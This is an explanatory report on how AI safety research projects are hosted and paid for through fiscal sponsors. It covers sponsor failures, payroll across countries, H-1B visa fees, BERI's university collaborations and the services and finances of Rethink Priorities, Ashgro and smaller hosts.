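The template is also meant to protect the fund from creditors whose claims come from the sponsor's other work. This protection is less certain, because those creditors have not signed the agreement and could dispute it in court.

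Restrictions make it wrongful for a sponsor to spend a project's money on other things, but they don't guarantee that the cash will be there. KQED reported that the San Francisco Parks Alliance, which sponsored more than 80 community groups, collapsed in 2025 after its leaders admitted spending at least $3.8 million of restricted money on operating costs. KQED's *How a Trusted SF Nonprofit Unraveled and Took Millions With It* (2025) reports that the alliance had about $1.6 million in assets and $4.6 million in outstanding obligations shortly before it closed. The groups said it had misused more than $1.7 million of their money.

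A project can look for warning signs in the sponsor's Form 990. Colvin suggests checking whether the sponsor's unrestricted net assets are negative and whether its total assets are smaller than the restricted funds it is supposed to hold. If both are true, the sponsor may already have spent its projects' money. But the form can appear almost two years after the trouble starts, so a project should also ask for recent balance sheets.

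The restriction also does not protect the fund from the project's own debts. For example, Social Good Fund's fee does not cover legal costs specific to one project, including those from employment disputes. Takagi warns sponsors that unused holiday can become a large bill if several employees leave at once.

### Overspending and late grants

If the funder pays the $500,000 in two halves, six months apart, each half provides $225,000 after the fee, or $37,500 a month, of which $31,250 goes on staff. If the team spends an extra $30,000 on computing in the fourth month, only $7,500 will be left for the sixth, which will not cover payroll.

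When a project runs out of money, the sponsor still owes the staff their wages because it is their employer. It can't take the money from another project, so it has to use its own general funds or stop the work before more wages fall due. A late grant causes the same problem, even if the team has kept to its budget. If the second half of the grant arrives two months late, the sponsor needs $62,500 for staff alone.

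Sponsors disagree about whether to lend in this situation. The template forbids projects to commit money they don't have, but lets the sponsor advance money against a grant that a funder has firmly promised. Colvin is stricter. He says the sponsor should not advance general funds, and a project without the cash to cover its payroll should lay people off. He makes some allowance for government grants that reimburse earlier spending, though these grants need experienced managers.

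The Parks Alliance is a good reason for caution. A programmes director who joined in 2017 found small unrecorded loans to sponsored groups and more than $400,000 in receipts that nobody had submitted to the city for reimbursement. But Colvin's rule seems too strict when a reliable funder has signed the agreement and the payment is a few weeks late, since losing the team would probably be worse than making a short loan. A sponsor with real reserves could reasonably lend a limited amount, but it should not lend against a grant the team only hopes to win.

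Layoffs are also slower outside the United States. The template makes staff "at-will" employees, whom the employer can generally dismiss without notice, and advises sponsors to check that local law allows this. British and German law generally require notice, so the sponsor would have to decide on layoffs while there was still enough money to cover the notice period. The four researchers would be safer with two months of payroll in reserve, though some funders may not want to pay for a reserve.

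### Paying people in other countries

A researcher in the United States can join the sponsor's payroll. To pay a researcher elsewhere, the sponsor needs a legal entity in that country, an employer of record there, or an independent contractor agreement with the researcher. According to *Special Projects*, Rethink Priorities hires through its own US and UK entities and uses an employer of record for many other countries.

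Hiring a contractor looks cheapest because the sponsor pays no employer's contributions. The researcher sends an invoice each month and pays their own taxes, insurance and pension. The risk is misclassification, or treating someone as a contractor when they are legally an employee. Courts and tax authorities look at the actual working relationship, whatever the contract calls it. In many countries, someone who works full time for one organisation, takes instructions from a manager and has no other clients is likely to be considered an employee. A specialist who builds one dataset for a fixed price, using their own methods, is more likely to qualify as a contractor.

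If the authorities reclassify a contract researcher as an employee, the sponsor may owe back taxes, social insurance, holiday pay and fines, perhaps for several years. The project would probably pay if it still had money. Because of this risk, the sponsor usually decides who can be a contractor. Social Good Fund makes the final decision, and since January 2026 it has required a written contract for any contractor who earns $2,000 or more in a year.

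Hiring through an employer of record avoids most of this risk, because the researcher becomes an employee under local law. The sponsor signs a service agreement with this company, which bills it every month for the salary, the employer's taxes and a fee. The company withholds income tax and pays the researcher in local currency. German law on leasing workers may apply to such arrangements, so the sponsor should check that the company has any licence it needs and how long the arrangement can last.

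Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety* includes a testimonial from the coordinator of AI Safety Info, who credits the sponsor with helping the project work out how to pay a global team. Ashgro chose the testimonial for its own website, so it is weak evidence of how smoothly such payments usually go.

A US charity that pays people abroad also needs records showing that the money served its charitable purposes. For an employee, payroll records and a job description provide much of this evidence, but payments to individual grantees need more. Staff at Manifund, a regranting charity connected with the prediction-market company Manifold, concluded in their working notes that they had to consider whether a grant was charitable before approving it and write down the reason, and that foreign grantees had to track their spending. The notes cite a case in which the IRS refused an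 organisation tax exemption because it had kept no records of whether the students it supported were eligible.

Researchers generally pay income tax where they live and work. An employee receives a salary with tax already deducted, while a contractor has to set aside money for tax. A contractor's fee of $50,000 is worth less than a salary of $50,000 that comes with a pension and paid holiday.

### Work visas and the $100,000 fee

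Researchers who stay in their own countries need no US visa. If one wants to move to the United States, the employer has to file the petition (El Cronista, *Trump administration updates USCIS form*, 2026). Under Model A, that employer is the sponsor. Rethink Priorities helps project staff apply for US and UK work visas.

The usual US visa for skilled professionals is the H-1B. The number of places is capped, so most employers have to enter an annual selection. Higher-paid jobs now have better odds. A job at the highest of four wage levels gets four entries and a job at the lowest gets one, according to Garfinkel Immigration Law Firm's *FY 2028 H-1B Cap Season* (2026). The next selection is in early 2027, for jobs that start in October 2027 or later. Universities and nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the cap and can apply at any time, but charitable status alone does not qualify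 a sponsor for the exemption. A sponsor that does a lot of research itself is more likely to qualify than one that mainly provides administration.

In September 2025 President Trump introduced a $100,000 fee for some new H-1B petitions, mostly those for people still abroad. A federal judge in Massachusetts struck it down in June 2026 (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026), and in July an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). Trump extended the fee for another year in September 2026. A court in California then blocked the extended fee too, according to Business Today's *H-1B $100,000 fee update* (2026).

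Garfinkel Immigration Law Firm reported that on 4 December 2026 the government still could not collect the payment but was continuing its appeals. The immigration agency has approved petitions, some of them late, without the payment and says it will collect it if the courts lift their orders.

Charities would have to pay if that happened, because the exemptions described in Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee* (2026) depend on the worker's situation, not on the type of employer. They cover, for example, people who already have an H-1B visa and people in the United States who are changing to H-1B status from another visa. A sponsor would owe $100,000 for a researcher it brought over from Kenya, but usually nothing extra for a foreign student who had just finished a degree at a US university.

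The Department of Homeland Security has also proposed a separate charge. Its *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would add $103,265 to every petition subject to the cap, including those for people already in the country. Universities and other employers exempt from the cap would not pay it, but a charity subject to the cap would. The proposal had not taken effect by early December. The ordinary fees for an H-1B petition are about $2,000 to $5,000, according to Pavithran's *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order* (2026).

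### The cost of a team in four countries

The table shows how a sponsor with US and UK entities could employ the four researchers for $375,000 a year. All the figures are assumptions, including the $625 monthly charge for each employer of record and the time between the decision to hire and the first day of work.

| Researcher's country | Employer | Salary | Employer's taxes and benefits | Employer-of-record charge | Total | Time to start |
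|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Sponsor | $100,000 | $20,000 | None | $120,000 | 2 weeks |
| United Kingdom | Sponsor's UK entity | $80,000 | $12,000 | None | $92,000 | 3 weeks |
| Germany | Employer of record | $80,000 | $16,000 | $7,500 | $103,500 | 4 weeks |
| Kenya | Employer of record | $50,000 | $2,000 | $7,500 | $59,500 | 4 weeks |

The two employers of record add $15,000, or 3% of the grant. A sponsor without a UK entity would need a third, which would add another $7,500. Hiring in a US state where the sponsor has no staff could take longer than two weeks, because the sponsor would first have to register there as an employer.

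Engaging the researcher in Kenya as a contractor would save about $9,000. The sponsor would avoid the $2,000 in taxes and benefits and the $7,500 charge, but would pay $480 for 12 international transfers, at the $40 each that Social Good Fund quoted for an outgoing wire in 2020. The same change in Germany would save about $23,000 at the same pay, but the researcher would probably ask for more to cover health insurance and a pension. Either saving could disappear if the authorities later decided that the researchers were employees, since both work full time under the project lead.

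Exchange rates could matter as much as the choice of employer. The grant is in dollars, but about $240,000 of the staff costs are in pounds, euros and Kenyan shillings. If those currencies rose by 5% against the dollar, the team would need another $12,000, which is nearly the combined cost of the two employers of record.

Moving the researcher from Kenya to the United States would be a much bigger decision. While the $100,000 payment is blocked, the visa fees would be small, but a sponsor subject to the visa cap might not get a place. Even if it did, the researcher could not start work before October 2027. If the government won its appeals and the payment applied, the visa alone would cost more than employing the researcher in Kenya for a year ($59,500).

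## BERI's support for university groups and independent projects

A professor does not need a fiscal sponsor to receive a grant or pay a salary, because the university does both. But universities can be slow or inflexible about some kinds of spending, such as hiring an engineer for one year, buying a cluster of computers or providing food for an evening workshop. BERI does this hiring and buying through what it calls university collaborations. The researchers keep their posts, and the research remains based at the university.

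In fiscal sponsorship, by contrast, BERI is the project's legal home. If BERI withdrew, a Model A project would have to find another legal home before it could pay anyone, whereas a university lab might lose an engineer but would keep operating.

The two kinds of support look alike to a donor because the money goes to BERI in both cases. BERI needs discretion and control over the gift, even if the donor names a collaboration. In 2023, for example, the charity Founders Pledge gave $881,000 for BERI's work with two Berkeley research centres and for a London training programme, according to Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

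### From one research centre to dozens of groups

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, founded BERI in early 2017 and asked for $50,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce long-term risks. The fund gave $14,838, all the money it had at the time, and other donors supplied the rest. The fund's *March 2017* explains that a charity outside any university could help several organisations and act faster than a university.

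BERI started with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. In its first grant proposal to Open Philanthropy, BERI (2017) described two early jobs. CHAI had arranged a workshop at short notice and outside working hours, when university staff were unavailable, so BERI hired an event coordinator. BERI also lent CHAI a web developer, who took over the website from a student and usually made changes the same day.

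Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, granted BERI the $403,890 it had asked for. In *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, Open Philanthropy explains that it made the grant because of its impression that academic institutions often struggle to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative support.

BERI's proposal also gave a reason related to careers. Universities judge young researchers mainly on their papers, so a student gains little from tidying up a software package or reproducing someone else's result in usable code. But an engineer who plans to work in industry can show that code to an employer.

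Later grants were larger. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* records a $250,000 grant in January 2019 for machine learning engineers to work with CHAI. According to Good Ventures, another $705,000 over two years paid for more of this work. Open Philanthropy then gave $1,126,160 for a computing cluster and a part-time administrator to help run it.

In May 2020 BERI invited other university groups to apply for free help. Sawyer Bernath, who began running BERI that year, wrote in *BERI seeking new collaborators* (2020) that it had already provided over $1 million of support. By July 2023 the figure was over $6 million, and BERI was looking for academics to join on a trial basis, offering them equipment, software, food, travel through an Uber account and expert help with research. In January 2024 BERI was working with 37 university groups and had two full-time core staff, up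 from one a year earlier (BERI, 2024).

In 2024 BERI spent $3.2 million on MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers and has since moved to its own charity. This was 45% of BERI's programme spending, and university collaborations made up the other 55%. As of 2026, BERI describes its work as "university collaborations and fiscally sponsored projects" and offers financial management, hiring support, grant administration and compliance help.

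### How a lab gets an engineer or a computing cluster

Philip Thomas, a computer science professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, works on Seldonian algorithms. These are machine learning methods that let a user set safety or fairness limits and that return a model only if it is very likely to meet them. Thomas wanted a software library that would make the methods easier for others to use, and he needed an engineer to write it.

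In late 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund paid $250,000 to BERI rather than to the university, to cover an engineer's salary for 12 months. BERI then advertised the job as part of its collaboration with Thomas's laboratory, saying that funding was secure for at least a year and that any extension would depend on raising more.

Austin Hoag, the engineer who led work on the library, had been an astrophysicist and then a software developer at Princeton. BERI employed him, while Thomas supervised the work and, according to the University of Massachusetts, also contributed to it. BERI therefore had the legal duties of an employer, and Thomas made the scientific decisions.

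The funder's main worry was that Thomas had very little experience of hiring and managing research engineers, so the money might not lead to productive work (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *December 2021*). BERI and the fund's evaluator both gave Thomas some help with hiring and management. The library exists, which suggests that the arrangement worked, though the university might also have managed to hire an engineer.

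Equipment works much the same way, except that somebody has to own it. At the end of 2024, BERI's accounts included equipment that had cost $708,508. If BERI owns a machine that a lab uses, the two should agree in advance who repairs it, who pays for the electricity and what happens to it when the collaboration ends.

Funders often support the same group through both its university and BERI. Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley, $11,955,246 over five years for CHAI's research and student training. For Anca Dragan's robotics and AI laboratory, it gave $59,400 to BERI and made a separate gift to the university. Funding for students and postdoctoral researchers naturally goes to the university, which already admits or employs them. BERI is more useful for short contracts and unusual purchases.

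The division is not strict. Open Philanthropy also funded CHAI's interns through BERI, with $500,000 over two years for stipends, software and computing.

### Delays and overheads

The evidence on delays is mostly anecdotal. The same-day website changes and the workshop coordinator are examples that BERI chose for a funding application. But the problem also occurs outside Berkeley. The Future of Humanity Institute, then part of the University of Oxford, wanted to work with the policy researcher David Manheim but could not pay him, according to Bergal and colleagues. The Long-Term Future Fund made a $70,000 grant that covered six months of his salary at a new organisation he had founded.

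BERI can also try people out before committing to them. In 2017, its policy was to give new contractors and employees a small project, typically lasting two months, before offering them a larger one. It argued that a university group would find this harder.

Universities usually take overheads from research grants, at rates that depend on the university and the funder. If a university added 15% to the direct costs, a grant of $250,000 would provide about $217,000 for the engineer and $33,000 for the university. The lab would avoid that charge if the donor gave the same amount to BERI, but it may save less than $33,000, because BERI has overheads too and universities often take less from a gift than from a formal research grant.

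BERI's collaborations are free to the research groups because donors pay for its staff. BERI had budgeted $162,490 (40%) of Open Philanthropy's $403,890 grant in 2017 for its own core operations. A new charity has to pay for its first staff before it has many projects to share the cost. In 2024, management and fundraising made up 5.5% of BERI's spending, which would be about $14,000 on a $250,000 grant. However, BERI counted nearly four fifths of its wages as programme spending, and some of those wages probably paid for administration that a university would class as overhead. The financial saving is therefore uncertain, but BERI's advantage is clearer when the university would take months to do something or would not do it at all.

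### Income, spending and reserves

BERI grew quickly after 2021. The figures below come from its tax returns, as republished by Grantable for 2021 to 2023 and by Siviq for 2024.

| Year | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2.80 million | $2.45 million |
| 2022 | $6.86 million | $3.43 million |
| 2023 | $7.27 million | $6.95 million |
| 2024 | $5.76 million | $7.57 million |

BERI says on its 2026 website that it has spent more than $33 million on programmes since 2017. That is plausible, since it spent $20.4 million in these four years. But the total includes MATS and grants to other organisations, so it overstates the help that went to university groups. BERI also gives the number of groups and projects as over 150 in one passage, but as over 115 and over 105 elsewhere on the same page. It may have updated only some of the text.

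Much of BERI's money has come from a few donors. By July 2022 it had received over $7 million from Jaan Tallinn, over $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy and over $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. In 2023 the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which runs many donor-advised funds, gave $4.8 million, equal to about two thirds of BERI's income that year.

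In 2024 BERI granted $193,600 to individuals in the United States and awarded $66,000 in prizes to 62 people abroad. A donor-advised fund could not have made these payments itself. BERI also gave $250,000 to Stanford University.

In 2024 BERI spent $1.8 million more than it received, partly because it transferred $1.5 million to the new MATS charity. It still passed both of Colvin's tests for a sponsor in trouble. It ended the year with $891,498 in unrestricted net assets, and its total assets of $4.5 million exceeded the $3.4 million it held under donor restrictions. It also had enough cash to cover the restricted money.

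### What collaborators told BERI in 2022

In January 2022 BERI sent an anonymous survey to 58 people, including at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations at the time. BERI had helped 47 of these people in the previous year. Twenty-eight people (48%) replied.

On average, respondents thought that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened without it, and that another 54% would have happened more slowly or taken more of their own time and effort. That leaves about 11% for which BERI made little difference. When BERI asked whether it had ever made projects slower or harder, 22 of the 23 people who answered said it had not, and one said it had done so for 20% of their projects.

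The comments were also mostly positive. People praised BERI's quick replies, and one described its help with processes that were "otherwise incredibly painful or impossible". Another said its advice was "90% good" but that they would sometimes have done better following their own intuition. A third had left a research organisation and no longer qualified for BERI's help, so their team had to move its operations elsewhere. A sponsor might have suited that person better, because its support does not depend on a university post.

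These percentages are rough. BERI averaged the answers as if every respondent had the same number of projects, which it acknowledges they did not. It deliberately favoured people it had helped recently, and satisfied people may have been more likely to reply. If all 30 people who did not reply had believed that all their projects would have happened anyway, the 35% would fall to 17%. Even under that extreme assumption, BERI would have made some projects possible.

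Survey respondents received a free service, so they had little reason to criticise it, and they could only guess what would have happened without it. The survey is good evidence that BERI was pleasant to work with and saved researchers time, but it cannot show whether the extra projects were worth their cost, because the respondents did not pay for them.

### Who oversees the work

A lab that gets an engineer or a computing cluster through BERI avoids the inconvenience of some university rules on hiring, purchasing and research. Critics could reasonably object to this, because those rules exist partly to protect staff, research participants and donors.

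One reply is that BERI replaces the university only for particular tasks. Professors remain university employees and must still follow the university's rules on their own conduct and research. BERI also has its own checks. In 2017 its executive director screened each request, considering its likely impact and whether somebody else could do the work. BERI's *Transparency* lists a conflict-of-interest policy, a code of conduct, audited accounts for most years and an outside mediator who takes anonymous complaints. Each board member must approve the tax return before BERI files it.

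This answer is good for laptops and catering, where a charity's ordinary financial controls should be enough, but less convincing for work that a university would give specialist supervision. Two core staff could not have closely watched the daily work of 37 groups, and BERI's board had only three voting members in 2024, two of them independent.

BERI's leaders also have close ties to the groups it helps and to its funders. Critch worked full-time at CHAI from 2017 to 2021, while BERI was helping it, and helps organise and advises the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Critch still chaired BERI's board in 2024. Such overlaps are common in a small field, and a board can manage them by keeping the person concerned out of the decision, but they make it harder to treat BERI's approval as an independent check on a project.

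Research on people is the most difficult case. Suppose an engineer employed by BERI runs a university lab's experiment in which paid volunteers talk to a persuasive chatbot. The university's ethics committee would normally have to review the experiment because a professor is involved, but the professor might wrongly assume that BERI's private funding removes the need for approval. The lab should consult the committee before the engineer recruits anyone, and agree with BERI on who will store the volunteers' data and handle their complaints.

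## Sponsors for projects outside universities

A team outside a university needs more help than a professor's lab does, because a charity has to employ the whole team, hold all its grants and take responsibility for all its work. Rethink Priorities and Ashgro both do this for AI safety projects. Rethink Priorities also offers to recruit a project's staff, train its managers and organise its events. Ashgro mostly handles accounts, grants, expenses and employment, and it takes only AI safety projects.

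### Incubated and sponsored projects at Rethink Priorities

Rethink Priorities grew from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to nearly 50 in its first four years, which gave its operations department plenty of experience in hiring people and setting up payroll. In 2022 the organisation began to offer that experience to others through its Special Projects programme. The programme had a team of three, separate from the staff who supported Rethink Priorities' own research.

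The programme covers incubated and sponsored projects. Rethink Priorities starts an incubated project itself, and when the incubation period ends, the project either closes or becomes an independent organisation. People outside Rethink Priorities own and lead a sponsored project, and they pay a fee. Strictly speaking, only the sponsored projects involve fiscal sponsorship.

In 2022 Rethink Priorities' incubated projects included a retreat on AI strategy, a platform for evaluating research, a careers service and Condor Camp, which trained Brazilian university students. The only sponsored project it named was Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, which its Special Projects team had also helped to launch. A year later, it listed Condor Camp among its sponsored projects. So a project can begin as the charity's own and later be led by the project's founders.

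Incubation can also include funding, which a sponsored project normally has to find for itself. Rethink Priorities offered three to six months of funding in *RP is looking for project founders in neglected animal areas*, a call for people to start organisations on subjects such as insect welfare and AI's effects on animals.

### What the Special Projects team does

Rethink Priorities' Special Projects team can write interview questions for a sponsored project, run its hiring rounds and employ the successful candidates. It can then help the project's managers set goals and carry out performance reviews. For a conference, it can find the venue, arrange the catering and keep the guest list. It also offers to write newsletters and business plans and to help run competitions. Services vary by project, and each project has one contact person in the team.

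The Rethink Priorities team coordinates and reviews grant applications. It will not write them or speak to funders on a project's behalf, so a founder who has never raised money still has to learn how.

In return, projects must follow Rethink Priorities' employment practices, including its policies on harassment and conflicts of interest. New organisations may be glad to have these ready-made, but a team with its own practices will probably find them more of a burden.

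Rethink Priorities gives these totals for the programme up to the end of 2025:

| Measure | Total |
|---|---|
| Expressions of interest in sponsorship | 195 |
| Projects supported | 15 |
| Direct project costs | $19.7 million |
| Project staff taken on | 114 |
| Hiring rounds | 16 finished, 3 under way |
| Successful visa applications, UK and US | 32 |
| In-person events | 20, with 500 attendees |
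| Special Projects staff | 5 |

The projects spent about $1.3 million each on average, but the amounts probably varied widely, since some projects lasted for years and others were small. Close to a third of the spending was in 2024, when Rethink Priorities expected its seven projects to spend $6.45 million by the end of the year.

The Special Projects team recruited 42 of the 114 staff, or 37%. The projects presumably found most of the others themselves or already had them before joining. Recruitment is a large part of the service, but a project can use the sponsorship without it.

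The 32 visas show that the team has experience with immigration, which matters to a researcher who wants to move to London or San Francisco. The total leaves out refusals, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. Rethink Priorities tells applicants that it cannot guarantee the outcome.

The programme's five staff are a small team for this range of work, but they also support few projects. Rethink Priorities' *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (2025) counts nine initiatives supported that year, fewer than two per staff member. A team of that size could not run hiring rounds and conferences for 40 projects.

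### Why 15 out of 195 is not an acceptance rate

The 15 and the 195 count different things, so dividing one by the other, which gives just under 8%, does not measure how selective Rethink Priorities is.

The 195 are expressions of interest, and the form takes only five to ten minutes. Some will have come from people with an early idea and no money. In its calls for 2024 and 2025, Rethink Priorities invited "new or updated" expressions of interest, so the same project may appear more than once. When the programme began, Rethink Priorities used the same form for people who wanted a job on the team or had advice to share. It may have removed those responses from the total, which it now describes as expressions of interest in fiscal sponsorship.

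The official total of 15 counts supported projects, some of which may never have filled in the form. Rethink Priorities named 15 different projects in its announcements between 2022 and 2025, including five it was incubating when the programme began. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations include a sixteenth, the Centre for AI Security and Access, so the official total must leave out at least one.

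Rethink Priorities also did not necessarily refuse everyone else. Some applicants will have failed to raise money, chosen another sponsor or set up their own charity, and others may still have been waiting for an answer at the end of 2025. To calculate an acceptance rate, we would need to know how many separate projects applied seriously and received a decision, which Rethink Priorities does not report.

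Timing probably affects an applicant's chances as much as quality does. Rethink Priorities expected to have room for new projects in early 2024 and from the beginning of 2025, and asked for expressions of interest by early January in both years. A good project that applied in June might have had to wait.

### Apollo Research, Epoch and the projects that remain

Apollo Research and Epoch are the best-known AI safety organisations to have used the programme. Apollo's work includes testing advanced AI models for deceptive behaviour. Rethink Priorities was sponsoring Apollo by 2023, and Apollo's chief operating officer, Chris Akin, says the sponsorship let it launch "far more quickly than we could have on our own". In 2022, Rethink Priorities helped Epoch hire for several research posts while Epoch's researchers were studying how the size of machine learning models had grown. Epoch's director,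 Jaime Sevilla, says the group could not have managed its hiring rounds without the Rethink Priorities team, which freed "hundreds of hours" for other work. Both Apollo and Epoch have since become independent.

These statements come from Rethink Priorities' own website, and a sponsor has no reason to publish complaints about itself. They can also be old. Sevilla's comment about "recent hiring rounds" appeared in the call for projects in late 2023, and Rethink Priorities was still using it in 2026, after Epoch had left.

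Even so, some testimonials are more useful than others. Sevilla names a particular task and says the help saved roughly a few hundred hours, which is a couple of months of one person's work and believable for several hiring rounds. Sarah Pomeranz, who runs Consultants for Impact, a careers network for business consultants, makes a much bigger claim in Rethink Priorities' call for 2025. She attributes nearly 90% of her organisation's impact over a year to her own full-time attention to its core work and a larger team, both of which the sponsorship made possible. But another sponsor might have made them possible too. None of the testimonials compares Rethink Priorities with an alternative, so a founder would learn more from talking to people from a project that left early or turned down an offer.

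Apollo and Epoch have left the programme, and its remaining AI safety projects are less well known. In 2025 they included Truthful AI, a research group that studies honesty and related behaviour in language models, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $572,000 for the institute that year and $325,000 for the Centre for AI Security and Access, both payable to Rethink Priorities. The Vista Institute for AI Policy was on the programme's 2024 list. The Global Challenges Project, which runs workshops for students on catastrophic risks, also appears to have stayed, since Rethink Priorities describes Apollo and Epoch, but not this project, as previously sponsored.

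Rethink Priorities also does its own AI policy research, so it could compete for funding with the policy groups it sponsors. At the end of 2025 it was building an AI Strategy team to advise funders and governments. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $28,000 for that team in the same round as the $572,000 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which Rethink Priorities sponsors. There is no sign that either lost money to the other. Still, a policy group that joins Rethink Priorities should ask what happens if both want to approach the same funder, particularly one that accepts only one application per charity.

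### Ashgro and the end of AI Safety Support

Ashgro grew out of AI Safety Support, a group that JJ Hepburn ran for people trying to enter the field. It offered a newsletter, health coaching, an online discussion space and fiscal sponsorship. Hepburn's *Shutting down AI Safety Support* announced an indefinite pause, and in the discussion of the post Hepburn gave burnout and a lack of money as reasons. The group had run out of money while waiting for the Long-Term Future Fund to decide on its application. Another donor could have paid for a year's work but hesitated, apparently assuming that the fund had doubts about the group. A few days after the announcement, Hepburn learnt that the fund was short of money.

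Hepburn's new project was Ashgro, a US charity formed in 2022. The group's separate Australian charity continued to support the projects it already hosted. Ashgro funds itself mainly by keeping a percentage of its projects' income, so it does not have to wait for one funder to approve a grant. It still depends on the same funders indirectly, because all its projects work on AI safety. If grants to that field fell sharply, many of the projects would shrink at once and Ashgro's fees would fall with them. Rethink Priorities spreads this risk more widely because it also works on animal welfare and global health.

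According to Ashgro, a project should be small or possibly temporary, and should get most of its money from grants or donations. A team that expects to rely on consulting contracts with AI companies would therefore be a poor fit, even if its work made AI safer.

An independent researcher who has been living from grant to grant gets a salary by becoming an Ashgro employee, and no longer has to do the payroll. The researcher must also follow Ashgro's rules on expenses, and has no separate organisation to fall back on in a disagreement with Ashgro.

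Ashgro's small, remote team spends much of its day answering requests, which it handles as tickets. Examples in an Ashgro job advertisement include advising a project on which expenses it may claim, sending money to prize winners and invoicing the UK government. Project leads can check their remaining funds in an online portal without emailing anyone. That should make overspending easier to catch, although the portal cannot show computing bills that have not arrived yet.

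The projects are varied and often tiny. Cause IQ's *Program areas at Ashgro*, which reproduces part of the charity's 2023 tax return, describes Orthogonal, a team that worked on the theory of aligning AI with human goals. The team ran a fellowship with three fellows and three mentors, held a two-week retreat for eight people and published 21 posts. AISafety.info, which appears in the return under its older name, Stampy, produces material for newcomers to the field. The return names nine programmes, and Ashgro spent $527,410 in total that year, so the programmes spent less than $60,000 each on average.

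More recent projects include AI Safety Camp and Catalyze Impact. AI Safety Camp is an online programme in which teams work on research projects. Catalyze Impact helps people start AI safety research organisations and relies on Ashgro for its own legal home.

Ashgro also publishes testimonials. Jesse Hoogland, who leads the research group Timaeus, calls Ashgro's team responsive and knowledgeable and says it handles much of the group's administration. The same caution applies here as with Rethink Priorities' testimonials. By 2025 Timaeus was receiving grants through its own corporation, so Hoogland may be describing an arrangement that has ended.

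### Ashgro's accounts

Grantable's *Ashgro Inc* gives these figures from the charity's tax returns. The return for 2024, the latest one, reached the IRS in January 2026.

| Year | Income | Spending | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $75,031 | $14,507 | $60,545 |
| 2023 | $2,104,518 | $527,410 | $1,659,711 |
| 2024 | $4,240,415 | $2,672,983 | $3,359,896 |

The assets would cover about 15 months of spending at the 2024 rate, but they are probably not a reserve, because projects often receive a grant at the start of a year's work and spend it gradually. A sponsor that is growing quickly will hold a lot of money that its projects have yet to spend. To apply Colvin's tests for a sponsor in trouble, a prospective project would need the full return, which separates restricted from unrestricted money.

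Only $40,320 of Ashgro's 2024 spending went on grants to other organisations. A sponsor that mainly used Model C would pay out most of its money as grants, so this fits Ashgro's description of itself as a Model A sponsor.

Donor-advised funds, which cannot pay researchers directly, appear to be important to Ashgro's projects. Grantable records $1,176,285 in 2024 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and $425,582 from Vanguard Charitable, both of which run such funds. Together they gave 38% of Ashgro's income that year. Manifold's charity made a much smaller grant of $7,810 for Cadenza Labs, a small research group, and few people would set up a new charity to receive that amount.

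Ashgro's 2024 return lists three officers, including Hepburn, who worked 40 hours a week with no reported pay. Before a project signs, a sponsor that depends so much on one person should be able to explain who would run it if that person left, especially since Hepburn's last organisation closed partly because of burnout.

In January 2025, Cause IQ listed Ashgro's California charity registration as delinquent, which means the charity may not operate or raise money in the state. Late paperwork is a common cause, and the problem may well have been resolved since, but a team based in California should check the state's public register.

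### Which projects suit which sponsor

The three researchers with a $200,000 grant and no common employer seem well suited to Ashgro. They work on AI safety, their project may last only a year, and they do not need a hiring round because they have already found each other. Rethink Priorities charges more for a wider service, much of which they would not use.

A policy group with $1 million that wants to grow from three people to ten has more reason to choose Rethink Priorities. Recruiting seven people takes a lot of a founder's time, and a bad hire is expensive for a team of that size. A group with two foreign researchers who need UK visas also has more reason to choose it, as does a fellowship that has to house 30 people for the summer. The Existential Risk Alliance, which ran a summer fellowship in Cambridge, said that Rethink Priorities' help freed it to hold 34 events for its fellows.

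A team that relies on the heavier service for all its hiring and budgeting can reach its third year without anyone who knows how to do either, and it will need those skills if it leaves the sponsor. Rethink Priorities offers training for managers, but a founder who plans to become independent should probably hire an operations manager well before the move. With Ashgro, the project lead has to learn some of these skills from the start, which leaves less time for research.

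### Smaller hosts

Convergence Analysis, a research charity that hosts a few outside teams, has clearer admission terms than either of the larger sponsors. A project must spend at least $100,000 a year, start within six months and have strong funding prospects. Its work must advance AI safety, AI governance or the reduction of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). After an introductory call, Convergence considers the project's charitable purpose, where its money will come from and whether there is room for it. Convergence accepts or rejects the project within two weeks of the call.

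The $100,000 minimum would exclude many independent researchers but not the team of three. Convergence has already hosted a project of about that size. According to Impala's *Convergence Analysis*, which draws on the charity's 2023 tax return, about $113,600 went that year to Modeling Cooperation, whose researchers build mathematical models of competition between AI developers. Like Ashgro, Convergence handles the money, contracts and tax filings, while the project recruits and manages its own staff.

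SparkWell is a programme of the charity Anti Entropy for projects that intend to become independent. A project joins for 6, 12 or 24 months, meets an adviser every month and works through the steps of forming its own organisation. Anti Entropy's *Accelerate your nonprofit’s path to impact* describes SparkWell as a "temporary home". It is therefore a poor choice for a researcher who wants to finish one project and then take a job, but Ashgro accepts such projects. SparkWell accepts projects on any subject and gives priority to those that could have a large global impact or reduce extreme risks. Anti Entropy runs background checks on applicants and their potential funders.

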